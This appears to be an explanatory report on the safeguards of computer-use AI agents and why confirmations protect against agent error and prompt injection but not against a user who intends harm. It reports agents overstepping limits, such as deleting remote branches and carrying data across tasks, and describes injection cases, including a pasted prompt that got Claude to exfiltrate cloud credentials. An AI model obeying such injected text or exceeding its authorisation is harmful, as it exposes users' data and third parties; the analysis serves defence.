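# Why confirmation prompts and other user-protection safeguards do little against deliberate misuse of AI agents

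## Computer-use agents and the three sources of harm

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a browser or computer through clicks, typing and similar actions. People use these agents to order groceries, book travel, sort an inbox or fill in forms. Because the agent works in real accounts and spends real money, the companies that offer these products have built in safeguards for the user. The agent asks before it buys something or sends a message, hands over control when a page requires a password, and on some sites pauses when the user stops watching. These safeguards give the user a chance to object, which protects them from the agent's mistakes and from hostile websites. They do little when the user intends the harm, because that user has no reason to object.

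OpenAI released an early computer-use agent, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes it as working in a browser under the user's direction and oversight. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released agents that do not need a user at the screen. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that each have their own computer. Claude Duet monitors a user's connected apps and continues its tasks after the user steps away, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026).

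### How the agent works

All these products run some version of the same loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes in five steps. A program sends the user's task to the model. The model requests one or more actions. The program carries them out in order, then captures the new state of the screen and sends the picture back. This repeats until the model stops requesting actions and returns text, which is either its answer or a request for help. The model plans each step from the screenshots but never operates the machine directly, and OpenAI compares the program to the hands on the keyboard and mouse.

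Each request specifies an exact action. In an example from a newer version of OpenAI's guide, a model has to type the word "penguin" into a search box. Its reply contains a left click at coordinates 405 and 157, followed by the text to type. A model can also scroll, drag, press keys, wait or request a new screenshot, which is often its first request. Some agents receive a page's text and a list of its buttons instead of a picture. Others write short scripts that combine many clicks into one step, a method OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model. All of these agents follow the same cycle of observing and acting.

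Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, a study of agents that operate phones, write one turn of this loop as a formula:

$$a_t = \pi(p,\; x_t,\; g,\; a_{t-k}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the next action and $\pi$ is the model. The model has four inputs: the system prompt $p$, which holds standing instructions such as the list of permitted actions; the current screenshot $x_t$; the user's goal $g$; and the last $k$ actions. The inputs do not include the user's reasons, so the model has to infer what the user is trying to achieve, and why, from the wording of the goal and what appears on the screen.

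### Who is involved, and what each party controls

The provider is the company that trains the model and makes it available to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It shapes what the model will do or decline to do, writes the rules of use and can act against people who break them. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for instance, the company may warn someone it suspects of a violation, or slow, restrict or end that person's access.

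The developer builds a product on the provider's model and can set some of its rules. Much of the developer's power comes from writing the program that performs the clicks. That program determines which sites the agent can reach, which actions go through and when a human has to approve one. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the task is to open a panel with the details of a parcel pickup, and the code rejects everything except screenshots and left clicks on the control that opens the panel. If the model tried to type something, it would get an error. For consumer products such as Operator, dots and Duet, the provider is also the developer. Duet works on a cloud-based computer and browser (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*), so the user does not need to write or run any of this code.

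The user gives the agent its task, chooses which accounts to connect, can add instructions during the work, and answers when the agent asks for approval. In most cases this makes the user the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose instructions it acts. By design, the principal has a good deal of authority. OpenAI tells developers that permission can come only from the user's direct instructions, never from anything on the screen.

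A third party is anyone affected by the agent's actions who is not its user, developer or provider. Examples include the recipient of an email the agent sends, the owner of a website it visits, and a person whose address appears in a file it opens. Third parties have no controls in the agent's interface, so they can influence the agent only through content it reads, such as a web page or an incoming message. This can be enough for an attacker, but a person whose data the agent is about to give away usually has no way to put content in front of it and no reason to try.

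The roles can overlap. Sun and colleagues describe an adversary who pays for access to a provider's model and uses their own machine to run the program that performs the actions. They also consider an adversary who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and then controls the model, the system prompt and everything else. Anthropic's policy counts everyone who submits inputs as a "user", including developers. When considering misuse, it is better to distinguish users from developers, because a person who only types requests into a finished product has far fewer ways around its safeguards than the person who wrote it.

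### The user, the model or the website

While preparing Operator for release, OpenAI sorted the risks by which actor might be "misaligned". A misaligned user might ask for a harmful task, a misaligned model might make a harmful mistake, and a misaligned website might work against the user in some way. OpenAI called these classes of risk harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections, and developed separate measures for each.

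The three sources of harm correspond closely to terms in the formula above. A harmful task enters through the goal $g$. A prompt injection enters through the screenshot $x_t$, which may show text that an attacker wrote. A mistake arises in the model $\pi$, when it chooses a wrong action even though the goal and the screenshot are harmless.

An agent error is a harmful action that the user did not want and would have stopped if they had noticed it. OpenAI measured how often this happened by running Operator's model, with its safeguards removed, on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. The sample was small and the model dates from January 2025, so these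 numbers are a poor guide to the error rate of current agents, but the errors do show how an agent can slip during routine tasks.

Some errors come from too much initiative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which concerns a programming agent, separates honest mistakes from what the company calls overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one example, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic lists a misaligned model as a separate danger. It uses "misaligned" more narrowly than OpenAI did for Operator, to mean that the model pursues a goal of its own. An action by such a model still meets the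 definition of agent error, since the user did not want it and would have stopped it.

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in a page, email or file that turn the agent against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a form of social engineering, comparable to phishing, in which the misleading instructions come from a third party rather than the user or the AI. Underhill (2025), in *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, quotes OpenAI's example for its Atlas browser, in which an attacker's email tries to make the agent drop the user's request and forward tax documents to the attacker. For Operator, OpenAI assembled 31 scenarios of this type. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them without any protection and in 23% with the final version of the model. Earlier versions had failed every scenario at some point, so the percentages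 show how much the defences helped, not how often a user would meet a successful attack.

An injection differs from an order in who wrote it. OpenAI advises developers to treat anything the user types into the prompt as valid intent, "even if high-risk", and to treat pasted text, uploaded files and web pages as possibly malicious. The sentence "forward the tax documents to this address" is therefore an attack when it appears in an incoming email and an instruction when the user types it, even though it leads the agent to take the same action.

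Deliberate misuse is the use of an agent by a principal who intends a harmful or forbidden result. The definition includes forbidden results because providers prohibit some things that a user may not consider harmful, such as impersonating another person without consent. The intent requirement excludes users who cause damage through carelessness or ignorance. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues did not consider intent and counted a goal as misuse if and only if completing it would violate at least one regulation from a fixed list. This makes labelling much easier and is a sensible choice for building a test set. But the result then depends on the list, which in their case also covers posts that advocate against marriage and having children, and the test treats a person who spreads a rumour in good faith the same as one who invented it.

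An observer cannot, however, see intention on the screen. Sun and colleagues make this point about fake reviews and the mass reporting of a competitor's posts. Each review or report looks ordinary, and the violation lies in the purpose and the scale.

OpenAI could estimate an error rate for Operator because errors depend on the model and the task, and anyone can rerun the tasks. No similar test can show how common misuse is, since that depends on who the users are. A provider can, however, measure in advance how the model responds to harmful requests, for example how often it refuses.

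Of the three sources of harm, agent error and prompt injection are the most alike. OpenAI's system card introduces prompt injection as the last category of model mistakes, because the model mistakenly follows instructions it should not trust. In both cases the user does not want the result, so a safeguard that draws the user's attention to the action may help, which sets them apart from deliberate misuse. Anthropic lists four reasons why a programming agent might take a dangerous action (overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model), and a user who wants the damage is not among them. That omission is reasonable for auto mode, which replaces the approvals a user would otherwise click through and is therefore meant to catch actions the user did not authorise, but it means that protection from the user has to come from other safeguards.

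### One email, three causes

Suppose the manager of a small company has connected an agent to her mailbox. The agent's screen shows a finished email to someone nobody on the staff knows, with a spreadsheet of the employees' home addresses attached. The agent's next action is a left click on "Send".

The agent may have misread an address. In this case, the manager asked it to send the file to the company's accountant, whose email address differs from the stranger's by one letter. In OpenAI's trial of 100 prompts, one of Operator's five most serious errors was sending an email to the wrong recipient.

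The instruction may also have come from a web page. In this case, the manager asked for a comparison of courier prices, and one courier's page contained a line in white text on a white background instructing any agent that read it to mail out the staff list. The agent mistook the line for part of its task.

In another version of the case, the manager wants the email to go out. The stranger is a man one of the employees moved house to avoid, and he has asked the manager where she lives now.

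The screenshot is identical in all three cases, and so is the danger to the employee if the man receives the file. The cases differ in who would object. If the agent misread the address or obeyed the courier's page, the manager would object, and she can cancel if the agent pauses and shows her the recipient. If the manager wants the man to have the address, the employee would object, but she is a third party whom the agent will not ask, and she cannot see the screen and probably does not know that the agent exists.

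The records behind the screen do differ somewhat. After a misreading or an injection, what the agent did doesn't match what the manager typed, and a person or program that compares the two might notice. When the manager intends the result, the two match. Her wording may not reveal her intent either, because an honest manager would also type "send the staff list to this address" if the address belonged to the accountant.

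## How confirmations, takeover mode and watch mode prevent mistakes

The manager can stop the misaddressed email only if the agent pauses before it clicks "Send" and shows her where the email is going. This pause is called a confirmation: the agent asks the user to approve an action before it takes effect. OpenAI calls the other two safeguards takeover mode, in which the agent hands control to the user at a login page, and watch mode, in which the agent pauses when the user stops watching.

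### Confirmations

OpenAI decided when Operator should ask for confirmation by grading tasks and actions on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. In general, the model should ask before it finalises anything that changes the world outside the conversation, such as sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In OpenAI's example, Operator can search for shoes and go to the checkout page on its own, but it has to ask the user before it completes the purchase.

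OpenAI gives two examples of what the user then sees. In one, the user tells Operator to send an email asking for a password reset. Operator writes the email, leaves it open in the browser and asks whether to send it. In the other, the user wants to delete every email under a certain Gmail label. Operator selects the messages and asks, "Should I proceed?" The question is useful even though both users had already requested the action, because the first had not seen the text of the email and the second may have forgotten what was under the label.

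The user can look at the prepared page, then approve, refuse or correct the agent. If the user does nothing, the email stays a draft and the messages stay in the mailbox, so an unanswered request only delays the task. OpenAI says this is meant to let the user intervene before a mistake has an effect.

In these products, the model itself recognises when it should ask the user. OpenAI taught it to do this with training examples, and later also with written instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company now puts a confirmation policy in the system message, where it can change the rules quickly if it finds a problem. Developers who build on the model can supply their own policy.

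### Takeover mode

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the product that absorbed Operator, the agent pauses when a task requires a login and prompts the user to take over the browser. The user types the password into the website and returns control. The agent then tries to continue from where it stopped, although it sometimes has to restart the run or prompt the user again. If the user never takes over, the agent cannot get past the login page.

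The system captures no screenshots while the user is in control, which OpenAI says helps protect passwords and other sensitive data. The model works from screenshots, so it cannot type a password into the wrong form or repeat it in a message if no screenshot contained it. A card number still visible when the user hands back control would not have this protection.

Takeover mode protects the password but does not limit what the agent does in the account afterwards. The browser also keeps its cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a signed-in user, so the agent may be able to return to the account later without another takeover. OpenAI advises users to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions.

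Claude Duet lets users provide passwords without taking control of the browser. Pogorelec reports that the user fills in a form inside the Claude app, which encrypts the password and sends it directly to the cloud browser. The browser then enters it on the website. Anthropic says Duet has no access to the password, cookies or sign-in tokens. An attacker could imitate the form, which creates a new risk for honest users. Anthropic tells users that a genuine request appears only inside the app and only during a sign-in they started.

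### Watch mode

Operator used watch mode on certain websites where a mistake could do more damage. OpenAI's example was email, where the agent might accidentally share sensitive information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a broader trigger, in which watch mode switches on when the agent uses its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account. It then stays on for the rest of the task.

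The agent can work as long as the user remains active on the page. If the user becomes inactive or navigates away, the agent pauses and a warning appears. The user can resume the task when they come back.

A confirmation protects the user only if the model asks for it, whereas watch mode keeps the user present for all the steps between confirmations. OpenAI lists watch mode among the measures for cases in which ChatGPT agent makes a mistake or fails to ask for confirmation when it should. However, the system can detect only whether someone is active on the page, not whether they are paying attention.

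### Why these safeguards also slow prompt injection

A prompt injection deceives the agent but not the user, who can still refuse the action when the agent asks for confirmation. In its addendum on o3 Operator, a version of Operator with a newer model, OpenAI (2025) describes confirmations, watch mode and the refusal of high-risk tasks as base layers of defence against injections. The main layer is a separate monitor that reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects anything suspicious.

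The models of the time needed these safeguards because they still followed some malicious instructions. Operator's final model followed injected instructions in 23% of OpenAI's test scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning. The monitor caught that one, and watch mode also covered it. ChatGPT agent's model ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of visual-browser tests, but it resisted only 67% of the attacks in which it had to fetch sensitive data for the attacker. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without confirmations or the product's other safeguards.

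If the model decides when to ask for approval, a prompt injection that misleads it about its task may also lead it to skip the approval request. To address a related risk, Anthropic placed Duet's approval card outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can answer the card for the user.

Newer models resist injections much better, partly by asking the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 100 test runs of dots in which the agent received 500 simulated emails per run, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded, even though the program that wrote them had a copy of the confirmation policy. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged the suspicious request, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought approval. OpenAI rewrote the policy and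 reports that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

### How often the agent asks, and what that prevents

The five most serious errors in OpenAI's trial of 100 everyday tasks were the kind a confirmation can expose. Besides the email to the wrong person and the misdated medication reminder, Operator twice removed email labels in bulk and once ordered the wrong food item. A user who saw the recipient, the date or the order before the final click could have stopped these errors. OpenAI says its safeguards, primarily confirmations, reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

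The company also measured how reliably Operator asked. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for a confirmation, a measure known as recall. Recall alone does not prevent anything, because the user still has to notice the mistake. As a simple model,

$$s = r \times c$$

where $s$ is the share of mistakes stopped, $r$ is the recall and $c$ is the share of mistakes that the user catches when asked. With a recall of 0.92, stopping 90% of mistakes requires $c$ to be about 0.98. OpenAI's figure concerns risk, so it may give more weight to severe mistakes, and other safeguards contributed to it. Even so, a reduction of that size assumes a user who reads almost every request carefully.

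Later models asked for confirmation at about the same rate. OpenAI reported 94% for o3 Operator overall and 100% for financial transactions. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. It scored 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes communications. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 94% overall for GPT-5.5, with 100% for financial transactions and 98% for high-stakes communications. The scores are not strictly comparable. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, it gave the two versions of Operator 90.8% and 92.1%, slightly less than it had originally reported. But the overall rate changed little in fifteen months, while the models came to ask before almost every financial transaction in the tests.

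Recall also leaves out unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be useless.

OpenAI published a more informative measure for GPT-6 Astra, which was how often the agent caused an outcome it should have avoided. The tests gave the agent tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the written confirmation policy. The table gives the results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

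| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

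The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate and cut its unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It made little difference to Astra except in transactions, and did not lower Astra's rate of data leaks. Astra without the policy still did better than Sol with it. Astra may still benefit from confirmations, because OpenAI trains it to be careful with consequential actions and it may ask for confirmation even without the policy. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the written rules, and probably understates how much asking for confirmation helps.

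None of these figures measures how much misuse the safeguards prevent. Recall measures whether the agent asks, and the Astra tests count outcomes that nobody had authorised. If the manager wants the stranger to have the staff list, an agent that asks her before sending it passes the recall test, and the email goes out as soon as she approves. OpenAI lists watch mode among ChatGPT agent's measures against harmful requests from users, but the test results it reports for that risk measure only how often the model refuses, so they don't show what watch mode adds.

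### Approval fatigue

Even honest users do not read every request. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people have to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The company describes this as a serious issue in its discussion of Duet, because "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval.

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request. But 62%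 of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

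Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and allowed only 6 that the tester rejected.

If users of a browser agent were as inattentive as these testers, $c$ would be 0.136, and a recall of 92% would stop only about 13% of mistakes. That is almost certainly too pessimistic for the manager's email, because a shell command is harder to judge than a recipient's name and the testers had none of their own files or money at stake. The drop during a session is more likely to apply to browser agents too, because it comes from repetition. It means extra confirmations can make the important ones less effective.

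Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since people choose their mode and may use each for different work. The comparison also excludes harmful actions that users directly requested, so it does not show that the automated check is better than manual review at stopping a malicious user.

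OpenAI also argues that constant requests for approval harm security. On its alignment blog, it gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex, its programming agent, took inside the company. Of these, 720 went beyond what Codex can do without approval, and under manual approval each would have interrupted someone. A second model, called auto-review, examined them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Users can take three requests seriously far more easily than 720, but this helps only if auto-review picks the right ones.

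### How dots and Duet decide when to ask

Watch mode would defeat the purpose of an agent that works while its user is away. Dots and Duet therefore need other rules for which actions they can take alone and which are worth interrupting the user for.

The safeguards on dots depend largely on whether an action changes anything. Between conversations, dots do only read-only research (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy without asking, but starts a refund request only after the user approves. Purchases have a stronger safeguard. Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet with payment tokens, so they never see the card number, and the user has to pass a Face ID check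 for each purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). It is harder to approve a purchase absent-mindedly with a face scan than with a click, but the scan confirms who is approving, not whether they have read the order.

Users can change which actions need their approval. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every action, even reading, to allowing all supported actions without further prompts. OpenAI warns that the most permissive setting carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes similar permissions for each action in the Claude apps, such as "always allow", "needs approval"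 and "block".

Beneath these settings, OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots because they work unprompted and over long periods. It also adapted auto-review to check their actions. To test the reviewer, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action became unauthorised, for example by deleting the part of a message that had allowed it. The reviewer generally performed well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had given permission.

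Agents also have trouble keeping track of permissions over time. In another test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks in which the limits of its authority often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the dots powered by Astra caused a severe breach. When a user explicitly changed a permission partway through a task, dots responded correctly in all 17 test cases, so the trouble seems to be with limits they have to infer.

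Pogorelec reports that Duet asks for approval before it sends potentially sensitive messages, makes payments or deletes information. The approval card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including any recipients, so the manager could spot the wrong address. Payments and account creation require approval every time, so carelessly approving one purchase does not authorize the next. The same rules apply to routines that run in the background. A separate automated check compares each action with what the user asked for, and a few actions are forbidden even if the user approves them.

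Another automated check looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages and browser uploads. If it blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check may miss some sensitive information and flag some harmless messages. Duet can send health and financial details only with the user's explicit consent, but the instruction to send them can count as consent.

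## Why a check that follows the user's wishes cannot stop the user

A confirmation lets the manager cancel a misaddressed email, but if she wants the stranger to have the staff list, she will simply approve. The general argument that a confirmation fails against a malicious user has three premises:

1. In deliberate misuse, the user wants the harmful result.
2. A confirmation blocks an action only if the user says no.
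3. The user understands what they are approving.

If all three hold, the confirmation does not block the action. This assumes that a person who wants a result and understands that an action will produce it will approve the action. People usually do, though they sometimes hesitate, for example because they fear getting caught.

In deliberate misuse, the user wants the result by definition; otherwise the case would be an error or an attack by someone else. Only the user's "no" blocks the action, but this is a design choice, and a provider could send the question to another person instead. Whether the user understands the action varies from case to case.

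A better model would not help the check stop a user who intends the misuse. An agent that recognised every risky action and described each one perfectly would still get a "yes" from the manager who wants the email sent. Better recognition and clearer descriptions do help against agent error.

### The argument in numbers

The formula used earlier for mistakes, $s = r \times c$, extends to harm of any kind:

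$$\text{share of harm prevented} = q \times d$$

Here $q$ is how often the agent asks before a harmful action, and $d$ is how often the approver stops the action when asked. When the user is honest and the harm comes from an agent error, $q$ is the recall $r$ and $d$ is the catch rate $c$. Both also cover harm that is not a mistake and approvers other than the user.

The table is only an illustration. It takes $q = 0.92$ from OpenAI's test of Operator and the 13.6% from Anthropic's study of coding testers. The other values of $d$ are assumptions, including the guess that one malicious user in a hundred backs out when the agent asks for confirmation.

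| Approver | $d$ | Harm prevented at $q = 0.92$ | Harm prevented at $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful honest user | 0.98 | 90% | 98% |
| User as inattentive as the testers | 0.136 | 13% | 14% |
| Malicious user, one in a hundred backs out | 0.01 | 0.9% | 1% |
| Malicious user, nobody backs out | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage point a provider adds to $q$ prevents $d$ percentage points of harm. Raising $q$ from 0.92 to 1 prevents almost eight points of harm if the approver is careful and honest, but less than a tenth of a point if the approvers are malicious users and only one in a hundred backs out.

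The inattentive tester and the malicious user both have a low $d$, for different reasons. Fewer requests and clearer wording might help the tester notice more, but the malicious user may read every word of the request and find nothing wrong with it.

An overall figure can hide this difference. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 harmful actions are errors and 20 are deliberate, and that malicious users never back out. If the users who make errors review confirmations carefully, the prompts stop about 72 of the 80 errors and none of the 20 deliberate actions. A provider could then report that its safeguard prevents 72% of all harm, even though 20 of the 28 harmful actions that get through are deliberate. If the agent asked for confirmation every time, the total would rise to 78%, and deliberate misuse would make up more than nine tenths of what remained. The real proportions are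 unknown, but the more errors a confirmation system stops, the larger the share of deliberate misuse in the remaining harm.

### Cases that strain the premises

A café owner tells her agent to post ten five-star reviews under the names of invented customers. She thinks of this as marketing and doesn't know that it is illegal in her country. The agent shows her each review before posting it, and she approves because the text is what she wanted. An ordinary confirmation prompt describes the action but not its legal status. If the prompt also told her that fake reviews are illegal, she might well stop. But it can't stop a user who reads that warning and approves anyway, because it leaves the decision to the user.

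Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts careless and malicious users in one category, "user misuse", which covers anyone who directs the agent to do something harmful. Its examples range from a person who doesn't understand a destructive command to one who intends the damage. The grouping makes sense for the defence Anthropic mainly discusses, which is to limit what the agent can reach, because the agent can't open a locked folder for either kind of user. It is less useful for judging confirmations, because a careless user may say no after seeing the consequences.

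The argument also holds only if the user still wants the action when the agent asks for confirmation. A man who has just quarrelled with his sister might tell his agent to post details of her illness on a public forum. He wants this when he types it, but seeing the finished post gives him a moment to reconsider. Some people will change their minds, though it is unclear how many. A prompt that appears within seconds leaves little time to cool down. An agent that works in the background might show the post hours later, which would help more, although the delay would be accidental.

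An honest user who cancels a misaddressed email has no wish to send it again, but a user who backs out of a deliberately harmful action at the confirmation prompt can give the same instruction the next time he is angry. If he backs out half the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that he backs out of three in a row is one in eight.

Suppose a thief steals a laptop on which the owner is still signed in to an agent, and orders three phones to a new address. If the approval request appears on the laptop, the thief approves it. If it goes to the owner's phone, the owner sees an order they never placed and can refuse it. The thief still understands and wants the harm, but the owner now decides whether the order goes through. ChatGPT Wallet's face scan for each purchase works similarly, since a thief would need the owner's face as well as the laptop.

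The same protection has to cover messages. One of OpenAI's examples of an Operator confirmation was an email asking for a password reset, which a thief with access to the mailbox would want to approve. Sending the request to another device can also fail, because the thief may have stolen the owner's phone too, or the owner may tap "approve" out of habit.

Companies face much the same problem when an employee acts against them. Suppose a salesman who is about to join a competitor tells his agent to send the customer list to his private email address. He will say yes if the agent asks him to confirm. But if the company's system asks his supervisor instead, the supervisor can ask why he needs the list at home. An employer can also set limits in advance. Anthropic lets administrators at business customers decide which folders its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open, and the salesman cannot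 override their decision. But if he needs the customer list for his job, the administrators will probably have allowed access to its folder, so the limit will not stop him.

These arrangements protect the employer, but not everyone the agent might harm. The manager who wants to pass on the staff list runs a small company. If she is also its administrator, she can approve the email and change the settings.

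In the last case, the user helps the attacker without knowing it. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file with the user's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

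The employee gave the instruction without wanting the result or understanding what the prompt would do. The person who wanted the harm wrote the email, so this is not deliberate misuse by the user. A plainly worded confirmation that Claude was about to send the credentials to an unknown server could therefore help in principle, because it would give the employee a reason to refuse. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, however, few testers noticed what they were approving.

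Anthropic concludes that only defences in the environment work here. A network rule can block the upload regardless of what anyone intended, and a file restriction can prevent the agent from accessing the credentials. An alert employee might still have stopped the theft, so "only" is a little strong. But a defence that relies on someone spotting one bad step in a long list of ordinary ones will often fail.

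### Two keys in different hands

In the cases of the thief and the salesman, the confirmation works once someone other than the wrongdoer answers it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed this arrangement, which they called "separation of privilege", among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because if different people or programs hold the keys, one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the command.

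Banks apply the same idea to payments. One employee enters a large transfer and another releases it. The system has to reject a release by the person who entered the transfer, because otherwise a dishonest employee could do both steps alone.

With a confirmation prompt, the agent proposes an action and the user must approve it. This guards against agent error, because a mistaken email is sent only if the manager also misses the mistake. In deliberate misuse, the manager controls both steps, since she tells the agent to propose the email and then approves it.

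A check is independent when the person seeking the harmful result does not control its answer. The owner's phone provides such a check against a thief, and the supervisor provides one against the salesman. Whether a prompt is an independent check can therefore depend on who answers it. Adding a second confirmation for the same user does not make the check independent.

A check must be independent of the user to stop deliberate misuse, but independence alone is not enough. If one bank employee in a hundred would steal, two employees picked at random would both be thieves in only one pair in 10,000. But a thief does not pick at random and will look for a colleague who is dishonest or who never reads what they approve. A supervisor as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would also miss most of the thefts.

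The bigger obstacle for a consumer product is that there is usually no second person available to approve an action. The best person to ask would be the employee whose address is on the staff list, because she is the one in danger. But the agent would have to work out who each action might harm, find a way to contact them and wait for an answer. It would also have to ask every employee before sending the same list to the accountant for payroll. Few honest users would accept an agent like that. For most private users, an independent check has to come from the provider, which can train the model to refuse or monitor how people use it.

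### Checks that compare the action with the request

Many of the automated checks that now replace human approvals are intent checks, which test whether an action matches what the user asked for. These checks still depend on the user, who wrote the request they test against. They look more independent than a confirmation prompt because the user cannot click through them.

Google announced such a check, the User Alignment Critic, for the agent in its Chrome browser in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a separate model built with Gemini. The agent's main model reads the web page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart, and the critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page content, so text on a malicious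 page cannot reach it directly. If it vetoes the action, the main model gets feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

The critic may stop two of the three versions of the manager's email, but not the one she intended. If she asked for a comparison of courier prices and a hidden line on a courier's page led the agent to attach the staff list, the action has nothing to do with her goal, and the critic should veto it. Google Cloud describes using the critic this way, to compare an action with the user's original goal when an injection tries to hijack the agent. If the agent got one letter of the accountant's address wrong, the critic might catch the error, provided the goal contained the right address. If the manager typed the stranger's address herself and asked the agent to send him the list, the action matches her goal exactly,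 and the critic should approve it.

Even a critic that checked intent perfectly would pass every harmful action the user had clearly requested, although it would stop every injection that led the agent away from its task. The isolation that protects the critic from malicious pages may also make such harm harder to spot, because it hides most of the context.

Chrome's limits on websites work the same way. Parker explains that a gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task and lets the agent read or act only on those. This keeps the agent away from a user's bank when the task is to order groceries. But if the user wants to find out where a former partner now lives, a site that sells home addresses is relevant to the task. Google also tests these defences with automated systems that generate malicious websites. This is a sensible way to test protection against injections, but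 it doesn't show how well the defences stop malicious users.

The critic is partly inspired by CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any untrusted content, and a second model, which cannot take actions, extracts information from web pages and emails. This information can fill in a value in the plan, such as a price, but cannot add a step.

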